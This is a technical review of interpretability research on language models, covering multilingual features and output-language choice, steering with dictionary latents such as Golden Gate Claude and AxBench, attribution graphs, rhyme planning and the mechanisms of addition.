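Harrasse and colleagues also studied what determines the models' output language. In the last layers, a few features fired on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. The researchers set these features to zero and added the corresponding ones for another language, using activations from a translated prompt. This moved the word in the new language much higher in the ranking of possible next tokens. Making it the top prediction usually required changing other features too or searching for the right strength, and the paper gives no success rate. Language switching therefore worked less cleanly than in Anthropic's example, though Anthropic changed early features that detect the language rather than late ones that help produce it.

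They report that 77% to 84% of the features specific to other languages are also specific to English, with more overlap as the share of English grows. These figures are hard to interpret because, under their definition, a feature is specific to a language only if at least half of the sequences on which it fires are in that language. A feature could meet this test for two languages only if exactly half of the sequences were in each, so the overlap should be close to zero.

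### When a model settles on an output language

Qian and Scherrer mapped this process using sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, it might do well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. One layer at a time, they copied the last-token activation from the successful prompt into the failing one.

As a control, they copied the activation from a successful translation of a different sentence. If both activations have the same effect, the patch must carry something general, such as the output language. If only the activation from the matching sentence helps, the patch carries that sentence's content.

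| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English begins | Content begins to transfer | Switch to another specific language begins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

The first two stages are clearest in Gemma. Patching raised the match with the English reference translation by about 8 points on a 100-point scale at layer 15 and by 28.5 points at layer 16, where the gain was the same whether or not the activation came from the same sentence. In a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with an activation from the same question rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. Accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing when the activation came from a different question.

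Qian and Scherrer interpret the first stage as a default to English. The experiment doesn't establish this, because the activations that caused the switch came from prompts that specified English, so they may encode that instruction rather than a default. A better test would use prompts that don't specify English and check whether English still appears.

The evidence for the third stage is weaker. Patches from prompts with an English target switched 68% to 94% of outputs to English, but at most 12% switched between Norwegian Nynorsk and Swedish, and 8% between Ukrainian and Russian. This stage's late position also seems to conflict with Dumas and colleagues, who found the output language in earlier layers than the concept. One possible reason is that Qian and Scherrer had the model translate whole sentences but changed only one position in the prompt, so the model could still attend to the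 original language name while it wrote. They caution that other positions may carry the signal.

*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) supports the earlier finding that models determine the output language before the concept, and adds that they determine word order before both. The researchers patched activations from an English-to-Dutch prompt about a red chair into an English-to-French prompt about a green car. In these phrases, French puts the noun first and Dutch puts the adjective first. In Llama 3 8B, patching at layer 14 made the model begin with the French word for "green", so only the word order had changed. From layer 17 it predicted the Dutch word for "green", so the language had changed too, and from layer 19 it predicted the Dutch word for "red", so the concept had also changed. This sequence held in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, although the separate effect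 of word order was often small. The sequence may be specific to translation, since Dumas and colleagues cite a study of factual recall that found the model determined the concept before the language.

Qian and Scherrer also tried to reproduce the switch to English with latents from Gemma Scope 2. For each layer, they selected three to seven latents whose top examples matched the languages involved, then removed those for the original language, added those for English, or did both. English outputs stayed at their usual 0% to 5%, compared with 76% to 97% when they patched whole activations. Wider dictionaries and stronger steering did not help. The 50 most relevant latents accounted for about half of the switching direction at layers 15 and 16, compared with roughly 80% at layer 13.

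Steering with latents also failed in Qwen, and the Llama dictionaries were too inaccurate to test. This is a partial failure to replicate Anthropic's language swap, which worked with dictionary features. However, Anthropic replaced features in several early layers of a cross-layer transcoder, while Qian and Scherrer steered one layer at a time.

### Neutral concepts or concepts tilted towards English

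Researchers agree more on the existence of shared representations than on whether these are neutral between languages. Much of the evidence for an English tilt comes from the logit lens, which takes an activation *h* from a middle layer and applies the step that normally turns the last layer's activation into predictions:

$$p=\operatorname{softmax}(W_U\,h)$$

Here $W_U$ holds one direction for each possible next token. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used these directions to study Llama 2, whose training data was about 90% English. When the model translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, its middle layers pointed to "flower". In the 70B model, neither language stood out in the first 40 layers, English dominated from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese in the last ten.

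Wendler and colleagues suggest that Llama works with concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They did not conclude that the model translates its input into English before processing it. Much of the middle-layer activation pointed in directions that have little effect on the next token, and the logit lens can't reveal what those directions represent.

Even a slight bias toward English words can make a model appear to think in English. If a concept gives the English word a score of 10 and the French word 8, the softmax gives English 88% of the probability that the two words share. Anthropic found such a bias in Haiku, where the shared features for largeness often had stronger direct effects on the English words "large" and "big" than on their equivalents in other languages. Anthropic concluded that Haiku uses genuinely multilingual features but has English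 as its default output.

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, make the stronger claim that models make key decisions in a space shaped by English. They had four models write 720 sentences each and checked whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2 27B, 69% in Mixtral 8x22B, 55% in Llama 3.1 70B and 41% in Aya 23 35B, which had the most multilingual training. English equivalents often appeared for nouns and verbs, but in Llama and Aya they appeared much less often for grammatical words.

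They also tried to steer the models towards a topic by adding a direction computed from example sentences. Directions from English sentences generally worked better than directions from the language the model was writing in. Steering gives stronger evidence than the logit lens because it changes the output. But if a model is best at English, English examples may also give a cleaner estimate of the topic's direction, even if the concept is language-neutral.

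The choice of measurement affects the answer too. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the logit lens with a method that groups activations by the language of the input text and finds which group a new activation most resembles. On the same activations, the logit lens results favoured English much more. In Llama 3.1, for example, the logit lens still gave English a large share in the third quarter of the layers, where the grouping method already favoured the language of the task. The logit lens detects output words and the grouping method detects traces of the input language, so neither is neutral. The study includes no interventions, so it can't determine which method better reflects what the model uses.

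The main results bear on the two views as follows:

| Test | Expected if concepts are neutral | Expected if concepts tilt towards English | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average a concept over several languages | The model can still translate it | The same | It can |
| Apply the logit lens to the middle layers | No language has a consistent advantage | English words appear first | English appears first in several models trained mainly on English |
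| Steer with directions from different languages | All work about equally well | English works best | English generally works best |
| Measure the effects of shared features on output words | Similar in every language | Stronger for English | Often stronger for English in Haiku |
| Train without English | Shared middle layers still form | They could still form, without the tilt | They still form |

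The averaging test can't settle the dispute, because an average of representations that are all biased towards English would still be translatable. The other results are consistent with a shared space that is biased by the training data. In *Separating Syntax from Language*, English words appeared in the middle layers of Llama 3 and Aya Expanse but not in those of mGPT, whose training languages were balanced. But mGPT has only 1.3 billion parameters and the other two have 8 billion, so size could also explain the difference. Repeating the steering test on models of the same size, trained on different shares of English, would show whether the advantage of English directions shrinks as the training data becomes more balanced.

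## Steering a model with one feature

Steering is the most direct test of a single latent's label. If a latent represents the Golden Gate Bridge, increasing its activation should make the model write about the bridge. Anthropic showed this with Claude 3 Sonnet in its best-known demonstration. Researchers who scored similar experiments on open models mostly got weaker results, and their work helps explain why.

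### Golden Gate Claude

In May 2024, Anthropic let the public talk for 24 hours to a version of Sonnet with its Golden Gate Bridge latent turned up. Anthropic's announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, describes typical answers. When a user asked how to spend $10, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. When Willison (2024, *Golden Gate Claude*) asked for names for a pet pelican, the model first suggested "Golden Gate". Anthropic stressed that it had neither given the model a hidden instruction nor trained it further.

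Anthropic didn't say in the announcement how far it turned the latent up. In the research paper, Templeton and colleagues set it to 10 times its highest activation on the dictionary's training data, and Sonnet described itself as the bridge. They usually tried values between −10 and 10 times a latent's maximum. At around 100 times, the output typically became nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Values within a latent's normal range were usually too weak to produce interesting results. The researchers suspect this is because they changed one latent at a time, while related latents often fire together in ordinary text.

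Some less famous examples are stronger evidence. When Templeton and colleagues set the latent for coding errors to three times its maximum, Sonnet invented an error message for correct code. At −5 times the maximum, it predicted what faulty code would have printed without the bug. When they set a latent for addition to five times its maximum, Sonnet said that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3. A direction that only promoted words about bridges could make a model talk about bridges, but it is harder to explain the arithmetic error that way.

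The team also compared steering with latents to a simpler method on seven concepts. For each concept, they took one or two examples with the concept and one or two without, and used the difference between the two sets' average activations as the steering direction. This worked about as well as the latent for two concepts and failed for five, including secrecy and sycophancy. But the team had picked concepts for which steering with the latent already worked, which favours latents. They acknowledge that the simpler method might match or beat latents with more examples, and that their comparison was not rigorous.

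### Clamping and adding

Anthropic steered by clamping, which means fixing a latent's activation at a chosen value. The dictionary first splits the residual-stream vector *x* into its reconstruction and an error, $x=\hat{x}+e$. The researchers replace the activation $f_i(x)$ of latent *i* with a constant *c*, rebuild the vector and put the error back. Everything except latent *i* cancels out:

$$x'=x+\big(c-f_i(x)\big)\,d_i$$

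The other common method adds a fixed amount α of the latent's direction, whatever its current activation:

$$x'=x+\alpha\,d_i$$

If *c* and α are equal, the two methods do the same thing on every token where the latent is off. They differ only where the latent is already firing, because clamping then adds less. This difference is small at the strengths Anthropic used. If *c* is 10 times the latent's maximum, clamping adds between 9 and 10 times the maximum on any token where the latent's activation is within its normal range.

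The choice between clamping and adding matters more at low strengths. Suppose a latent has a maximum of 5 and the researcher sets both *c* and α to 8. On a token where the latent is already at its maximum, clamping raises it to 8, while adding raises it to 13. Such tokens are likely during steering, because the latent starts firing by itself once the model has written the name of the bridge.

### The Eiffel Tower in Llama

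*The Eiffel Tower Llama* (Louapre, 2025) is the most thorough attempt to reproduce the demonstration. It used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and a published set of dictionaries covering seven of the model's 32 layers. One latent at layer 15, near the middle, clearly fired on the Eiffel Tower, with a highest recorded activation of 4.77.

Informal tests on Neuronpedia showed that a suitable strength was hard to choose. When Louapre asked the model who it was, adding 8 times the latent's direction made it claim to be a large metal structure, and adding 11 times produced repetitive gibberish. When the prompt asked for business ideas, a strength of 8 had no obvious effect, while 11 made the model clearly mention the tower. Anthropic's range of 5 to 10 times the maximum activation would mean strengths of about 24 to 48 for this latent, but almost anything above 20 produced gibberish.

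To measure this, Louapre had another language model, GPT-OSS, rate each answer from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

$$S=\frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{s_{\text{concept}}}+\dfrac{1}{s_{\text{instruction}}}+\dfrac{1}{s_{\text{fluency}}}}$$

If any rating is zero, the overall score is zero. An unsteered model scores zero because it doesn't mention the tower, and a model that only repeats "Eiffel" scores zero because it ignores the instruction.

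Across 50 prompts, strengths below 5 left the model almost unchanged. Between 5 and 10, the model mentioned the tower more often, but its fluency and instruction-following fell abruptly. Above 10, it mentioned the tower less often, and some outputs were just the letter E repeated. The best strength was 8.5, which is 1.8 times the latent's maximum and a little over half the length of a typical activation vector at layer 15 (about 15).

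The length of the activation helps explain the gibberish. Llama rescales the residual stream before each block, so adding a large vector shrinks everything else. If an activation has length 15, adding a perpendicular vector of length 8.5 leaves the original content at 87% of its former size after rescaling. Adding one of length 48, which is 10 times the latent's maximum, leaves it at 30%.

It also suggests why Anthropic could use such high multiples. A latent's maximum is a poor unit for comparing steering strength across models, because it can be large or small relative to the whole activation. If the bridge latent's maximum were 5% of the length of a typical Sonnet activation, 10 times the maximum would be half that length, close to what worked in Llama. That is plausible because Sonnet's dictionaries divide each activation among up to 300 latents. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic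 hasn't disclosed how long Sonnet's activations are.

Louapre then tested the best strength on 400 new prompts. On average, the steered model scored 1.03 for the concept, 1.35 for instruction-following and 0.78 for fluency. Its overall score was 0.44, compared with 1.67 for the unsteered model when its system prompt told it to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response.

An average overall score of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the steered answers scored zero, because the lowest possible score above zero is 1, for an answer rated 1 on all three criteria. The averages for the separate criteria don't show this, because one answer can be fluent but never mention the tower while another mentions it in gibberish.

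Three changes to the procedure had different effects:

- Clamping the latent at 8.5 instead of adding 8.5 increased mentions of the tower and did not make the answers worse in other ways.
- Sampling less randomly and penalising repeated tokens made the answers more fluent.
- Steering two or eight Eiffel Tower latents at once, in up to four layers, helped only marginally. Fluency and instruction-following improved, but mentions of the tower decreased slightly.

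Louapre suggests that clamping might work better than adding the direction because it prevents extreme activations or because it overcomes other features that suppress the tower. The first explanation is more likely because, under Anthropic's formula, clamping never increases the direction by more than simple addition does at the same setting. But preventing extreme activations should also have improved fluency, and clamping did not.

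The result of steering with several latents together is some evidence against Templeton and colleagues' explanation of why they needed such high values. If the cause were that related latents stayed off, turning on more of them should have helped considerably. However, the latents Louapre chose all represented the tower itself, not Paris or landmarks in general, so they may have been redundant. The search for the best combination of strengths was also noisy and may have missed it.

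Even the improved versions did worse than the model given a system prompt. Louapre mentions that about 20% of prompts still produced a zero on at least one criterion, presumably with one of these versions. That would put the overall score at 0.8 or higher, which is much better than 0.44 but possibly only half the prompted model's score.

### A benchmark with hundreds of concepts

Steering toward one landmark doesn't show how well latents steer in general. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They took the concepts from Neuronpedia's automatic labels for Gemma Scope latents and steered with the latent that each label described.

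For each concept, the model answered 10 general instructions at 14 steering strengths. GPT-4o mini rated the answers on the three criteria that Louapre later adopted. The researchers used half the instructions to choose the best strength for each concept and the other half to calculate the score.

They compared latents with several alternatives. For prompting, a language model wrote an instruction to include the concept. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. The difference-in-means method resembles Anthropic's comparison but uses 144 labelled examples per concept. ReFT-r1, the team's own method, learns a single direction from the same examples by training it both to detect the concept and to steer towards it. These are the average overall scores, out of 2:

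| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| LoRA | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Difference in means | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Latent, adding | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Latent, clamping | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

Prompting scored more than five times as high as adding a latent's direction. By the same reasoning as for the Eiffel Tower, at least 83% of the answers steered by adding the direction must have scored zero. ReFT-r1 also steers with a single direction, so the poor result does not reflect a limit on what one direction can do.

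The benchmark puts latents with inaccurate labels at a disadvantage. The other methods learn each concept from its label, or from examples written to fit it, so they still target the concept being tested even if the label misdescribes the latent. But a latent that fires on "coffin" and has a label about coffee, like the one Ronge and colleagues found in Llama, would score zero because it would steer towards the wrong concept. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the result, since Neuronpedia's labels often describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

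Using labelled examples to select the latent that best detected each concept raised the average detection AUROC from 0.70 to 0.92. It did not improve steering, which scored 0.157 compared with 0.165 for the original latents. A latent that detects a concept well can therefore be ineffective at making the model express it.

The poor result for clamping conflicts with Louapre's, and it is odd in itself because most of the test instructions have nothing to do with the concept. The latent should therefore usually be inactive, and clamping and adding should then be identical. Wu and colleagues also found that clamping to very low values changed the model's behaviour in much the same way as clamping to high values. Under Anthropic's formula, setting an inactive latent to a low value should do almost nothing.

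Clamping may score low in *AxBench* because the paper's formula calculates a latent's current value without the JumpReLU step that sets weak values to zero. If the code also omits this step, it subtracts a value even when the latent is off, so the intervention differs from Anthropic's. The formula may only be shorthand, but until someone checks the code, the low scores are weak evidence against Anthropic's method.

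### Choosing latents that steer well

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov replied to such results in their 2025 paper *SAEs are good for steering if you select the right features*. They proposed an output score, which uses a latent's effect on the model's output, rather than the text that activates it, to estimate how well the latent can steer.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this idea along with a new way of labelling latents. They replaced automatic descriptions with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and worked in four steps:

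1. For each latent in a Gemma Scope dictionary, they measured the share of tokens in each post on which it fired.
2. They checked how well a high share predicted each tag, such as "baseball", using a version of the F1 score that doesn't depend on how common the tag is.
3. They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with a low output score.
4. They kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag for each site.

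They then clamped these latents in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, chose a strength for each one and scored the answers with the *AxBench* criteria. Latents for several of the sites steered about as well as LoRA had in *AxBench*, where it scored about 0.6 on this model. The method also worked at layer 17, which they had not used while developing it. Prompting still did better overall, but the gap mostly closed on the concept rating alone.

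The model, for example, correctly translated "good evening" into French with a latent for alcohol turned up, but then advised the user to drink responsibly. The judge sometimes missed successes, as when it gave a zero for the concept after a latent for ornithology turned a biography of Walt Disney into the life of a small bird.

The output score mattered less than the title of Arad and colleagues' paper suggests, since Jørgensen and Hansen's results were only modestly worse without it. Jørgensen and Hansen's method selected latents mainly by how well they detected a tag, and those latents also steered well. This seems to contradict *AxBench*, in which Wu and colleagues found that choosing better detectors did not help. One difference is that Wu and colleagues had to find a latent for every concept on their list, even if the dictionary had no good one, while Jørgensen and Hansen could drop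 such concepts and keep the best matches.

Because of that freedom, their result shows only that a dictionary contains some latents that steer well, not that a typical latent does. The tags were also simpler than many of Neuronpedia's labels, which improved the scores for prompting too. The researchers could not get the method to steer Llama 3.1 8B Instruct well with the *Llama Scope* dictionaries. Those dictionaries come from the base model and reconstructed Llama's activations poorly in Qian and Scherrer's tests, so the cause may be the dictionaries rather than Llama. Louapre's partial success with other dictionaries for the same model also suggests this.

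### Why Anthropic's results looked better

Selection probably explains much of the gap. Jørgensen and Hansen also steered with 100 random latents, using the Neuronpedia labels, and got scores close to the low ones in *AxBench*. The latents their method selected did better than random ones even when both kept their Neuronpedia labels, so the choice of latent matters as well as the label. Anthropic's researchers could try many latents and present the ones that worked. But selection isn't the whole explanation, because Louapre also chose a latent with a clear meaning and still scored only 0.44 overall at first.

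The demonstrations also had to meet an easier standard. Anthropic reported no scores for Golden Gate Claude and warned in its announcement that the model might behave in unexpected or jarring ways. People enjoyed the demonstration because the bridge came up where it didn't belong. *AxBench* gives a score of zero to an answer that mentions the bridge but ignores the user's request. Some of Golden Gate Claude's famous answers might have failed by the same criteria, but nobody can now check how many.

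Dictionary width is a less convincing explanation. The bridge latent comes from Anthropic's 34M dictionary, but the latents for coding errors and addition come from the 1M one, and their effects were at least as impressive. Jørgensen and Hansen got their good results with only about 131,000 latents. A wider dictionary is more likely to have a latent for a particular landmark, but effective steering doesn't seem to require a very wide dictionary.

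The evidence on model size is mixed. In *AxBench*, the score for adding a latent's direction was almost the same in the 2B and 9B models, while the score for clamping doubled from a very low level. Prompting also improved by half in the larger model, so size did not help latents catch up with prompting. Both models may be far too small to predict how Sonnet behaves. A larger model might recover better from a disturbance in its middle layers, which would widen the range of steering strengths that work. Researchers could test this on Llama 3.3 70B with Goodfire's dictionary, using the same landmarks, clamping formula and judge as in the smaller models.

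## Features as steps in a computation

Steering shows that a feature can change what a model writes, but not what the feature does without intervention. To study this, Anthropic's researchers built attribution graphs, which map how features influence one another, as they did for the multilingual antonym prompts. They reported several other computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku and described the method in enough detail for others to try it on open models.

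### How an attribution graph works

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) start building a graph for a prompt by replacing the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they did this to an 18-layer research model using their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about half of the test prompts.

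For the prompt under study, the researchers therefore add back whatever the transcoder got wrong, as "error nodes" that influence the result but have no interpretation. They also fix the attention patterns (how much each position reads from each earlier one) at their original values, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. The influence of one feature on another is then linear. If feature *s* has activation $a_s$ and a weight $w_{s\to t}$ connects it to feature *t*, the value of *t* before its threshold is a simple sum:

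$$h_t=\sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

Suppose a Dallas feature has an activation of 4 and connects to a Texas feature with a weight of 0.5, so it contributes 2. If everything else contributes 1, the Texas feature has an activation of 3, and two-thirds of that comes from the Dallas feature. The researchers discard the least influential nodes and group similar features by hand.

A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers test its predictions by suppressing or inserting features in the original model. Fixing the attention patterns also leaves part of the computation unexplained. When Haiku answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer to a feature for text following "(B)", which doesn't explain how the model picked the correct option. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) estimate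 that graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they published are successes.

### Two claims about Claude 3.5 Haiku

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this by recalling a memorised link between the two cities or by first identifying the state as Texas. In the graph, Dallas features activated Texas features, which combined with features for capitals to promote "Austin". The graph also contained a direct path from Dallas to Austin.

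Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas ones, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made Haiku name other state capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features, taken from a prompt about Oakland, made it answer "Sacramento". The swap is the stronger evidence that Haiku uses the state as an intermediate step, because changing the state features would not change the answer to "Sacramento" if Haiku had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin.

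The other claim is that features for a rhyming word can be active before Haiku begins a line and affect how it writes that line. Given "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active on the newline between the two lines. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the second line ended in "a powerful habit" instead, and the words leading up to the ending also changed. Intervening at other positions had no effect. The researchers also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Haiku ended its line with the corresponding word in 70% of cases.

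"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports features for planned words in only about half of the poems it examines. Claude 3.5 Haiku may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

### The joint replication of August 2025

Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI (a non-profit research group) and Decode (which runs Neuronpedia) published attempts to repeat this work on open models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme had written a public library, Circuit Tracer, that supported Gemma 2 2B, a one-billion-parameter Llama model and later Qwen3-4B. EleutherAI wrote a separate library, and Goodfire built its own graphs for GPT-2.

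The joint report, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduce, states that these efforts reproduced many of the original findings. The graphs were generally sensible, though some parts were missing or uninterpretable. But the behaviours and mechanisms in these small models were often less "exciting" than Haiku's, partly because a graph can't reveal a sophisticated method for a task the model can't do.

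Two-step recall does seem to carry over to open models. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) briefly remark that circuits for this kind of reasoning in Gemma 2 2B look similar to those in Claude, a vastly larger model, but they don't measure the similarity. Measuring how often swaps like the one from Texas to California succeed across many cities and states would provide stronger evidence.

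Anthropic's preference for cross-layer transcoders also held up. In GPT-2 and the small Llama model, they generally had higher replacement scores than transcoders that each cover one layer, even with the same number of parameters. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the prompt through features without passing through error nodes. In another GPT-2 experiment, further training brought the replacement model's predictions closer to the original's, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

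The report lists three failures that its contributors found particularly notable:

- Error nodes are sometimes so common that they block any attempt to trace the important steps.
- Transcoders can "shatter" geometric structure in a model's activations. Their training rewards them for preserving information, not for preserving its shape.
- Each graph covers one prompt. It can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds any two numbers.

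### Looking for a known mechanism in GPT-2

Most graphs are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* avoids this by using a task whose mechanism other researchers had already worked out. GPT-2 small has to continue "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. A 2023 study had found MLP neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress earlier ones.

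Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with about 590,000 features and built a graph for this prompt. It then varied the starting year and measured which end years each influential feature promoted. Many of the features were relevant, and several fired just before the larger numbers in ordinary text. One fired before a later date written in Roman numerals.

The general rule was harder to see in the features than in the neurons. One of the strongest features favoured end years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 1762 for a war that began in 1790. Another affected the prediction only for starting years from 6 to 14, and a third only for 11. Others promoted even numbers or multiples of 5, and one promoted small numbers, which are usually wrong for this task.

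Goodfire suggests that selecting features over many prompts might give clearer results. That would probably remove some irrelevant features, but it wouldn't broaden narrow ones, such as a feature that works only for 11, which is closer to an entry in a lookup table than to a rule for comparing numbers.

### Rhyme planning in open models

The first test of rhyme planning in an open model was negative. In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot line to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They looked for a latent that promoted "habit" in advance and, when suppressed, changed both the ending and the words before it, but found none. Latents promoting "habit" affected the output only at the last step, where the model combined cues about sound and about compulsion ("had to grab")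 to select the word.

A single poem is weak evidence, because Anthropic found planned words in only half of Haiku's poems. The test would also miss a plan for a sound, such as "-it", if the latent didn't specifically promote "habit". The open model did plan in some programming tasks. While writing a call to sort a list of pairs, it was already preparing the "1" that would select the second item of each pair.

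In *What's the plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model, they computed the difference between its average activations on first lines ending in one rhyme sound and on first lines ending in another, then added 1.5 times that difference at a single token. They did not use feature dictionaries.

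Steering applied to the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in every model, though less reliably in the models that were worst at rhyming. It often changed the middle of the second line too. Without steering, Gemma 2 9B followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering the first line's last word to change the rhyme doesn't by itself show planning, because it would also work if the model used the first line only when choosing the final word of the second. To test for planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All 23 models produced the intended rhyme more often than chance, so steering had already shaped the earlier words of the second line to fit that rhyme. They conclude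 that planning is universal in models with a billion parameters or more, though weaker in small ones.

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more cautious conclusion using attribution graphs for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In the larger models, features that detect the approaching end of a couplet's second line make the model attend back to the end of the first line and pick up the rhyme sound there. Suppressing the original rhyme features and amplifying those for another sound changed the rhyme in the 8B and 14B models with about 40% accuracy.

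To test whether this steering also made the rest of the line fit the new rhyme, the researchers took lines written with and without steering, removed the last word of each, and steered the model towards the new rhyme again. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered lines did not lead up to it any better than the unsteered ones.

Both studies may be right. Maar and colleagues' test can detect preparation that starts only a few words before the end, and Hanna and Ameisen did find features in Qwen3-14B that plan short phrases such as "in the night". Their rule for selecting rhyme features also misses many, which would weaken the steering and make adaptation harder to detect.

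Model size had a clearer effect on a simpler task. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Only Qwen3-14B reliably chose "an" where it was needed, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Amplifying the planned word's features fivefold made the 4B and 8B models much more likely to choose "an", so they had the mechanism but often failed to use it.

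### Whether the plan sits at the newline

Anthropic's claim was also about location, since Haiku's planned words were active on the newline. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested this in 14 models by copying activations from a prompt with a different rhyme. The table gives the percentage of second lines that took the other prompt's rhyme when they copied all layers at one position:

| Model | Copied at the first line's last word | Copied at the newline |
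|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |

Only Gemma 3 27B used rhyme information at the newline to choose its rhyme. Around layer 30, that information moves there from the last word of the line, mostly through five attention heads (the units that carry information between positions). Linear probes could also read rhyme information at the newline in the other large models, but copying the activations at that position barely affected the rhyme, so probing alone would have led to the wrong conclusion that these models used it too.

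The experiment used only five pairs of prompts, but the gap between Gemma 3 27B and the other models is far too large for the small sample to explain. Maar and colleagues also found a pronounced effect at the newline in Gemma 3 27B and only one other model, Gemma 2 9B. Model size alone can't explain the effect, since Llama 3 70B lacks it and a 9B model has it. Architecture or training must matter too, though neither study identifies what differs.

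Anthropic's finding has replicated in two open models, but both studies mainly measured the rhyme sound, whereas Anthropic reported features for specific words. Inserting a chosen word's features at the newline in Gemma 3 27B, over a random set of poems, would more closely match the test in which Haiku scored 70%.

### Addition by rotation or by table

Anthropic's graph for the sum 36 + 59 shows Haiku working along parallel paths. Some features estimate the size of the answer, and others find its last digit. The key step uses "lookup table" features, such as one that fires when Haiku adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 and promotes answers ending in 5. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that Haiku has memorised the addition table for one-digit numbers.

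Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something different in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted the activations for the numbers 0 to 99 with a generalised helix, which combines a straight line with several circles:

$$\text{helix}(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \dots,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_4},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_4}\right]^{\top}$$

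The matrix *C* places the shape in activation space, and the periods *T* are 2, 5, 10 and 100. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, the model adds 0.6 of a turn to 0.9 of a turn. The total, 1.5 turns, is the same point as 0.5, so the answer ends in 5. On the circle with period 100, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95, which gives 95. The researchers call this the Clock algorithm.

To check that the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave them a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the fitted helix for the right number. In GPT-J, this raised the correct answer's score by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activation and 6.1 for an equal number of principal components. The helix for the answer also described the activations at the end of the prompt well, but it had a weaker effect in Llama than in the other two models. They could not isolate how the MLPs turn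 two helices into one.

Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath give this as their example of shattered geometry, since graphs for addition show lookup features and no helix. Ameisen and colleagues explain why such features arise. A transcoder feature adds up its inputs and applies a threshold. If $h(a,b)$ is its value before the threshold, and the two numbers contribute separately, then

$$h(1,4)+h(2,3)=h(1,3)+h(2,4)$$

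A feature for "the sum is 5" should be positive for both pairs on the left, but then it must also be positive for at least one pair on the right, where the sums are 4 and 6. A single feature therefore can't detect a sum in one step, so the transcoder needs intermediate features for narrower combinations of inputs. It would need them whether the model adds by rotating a helix or by using a lookup table.

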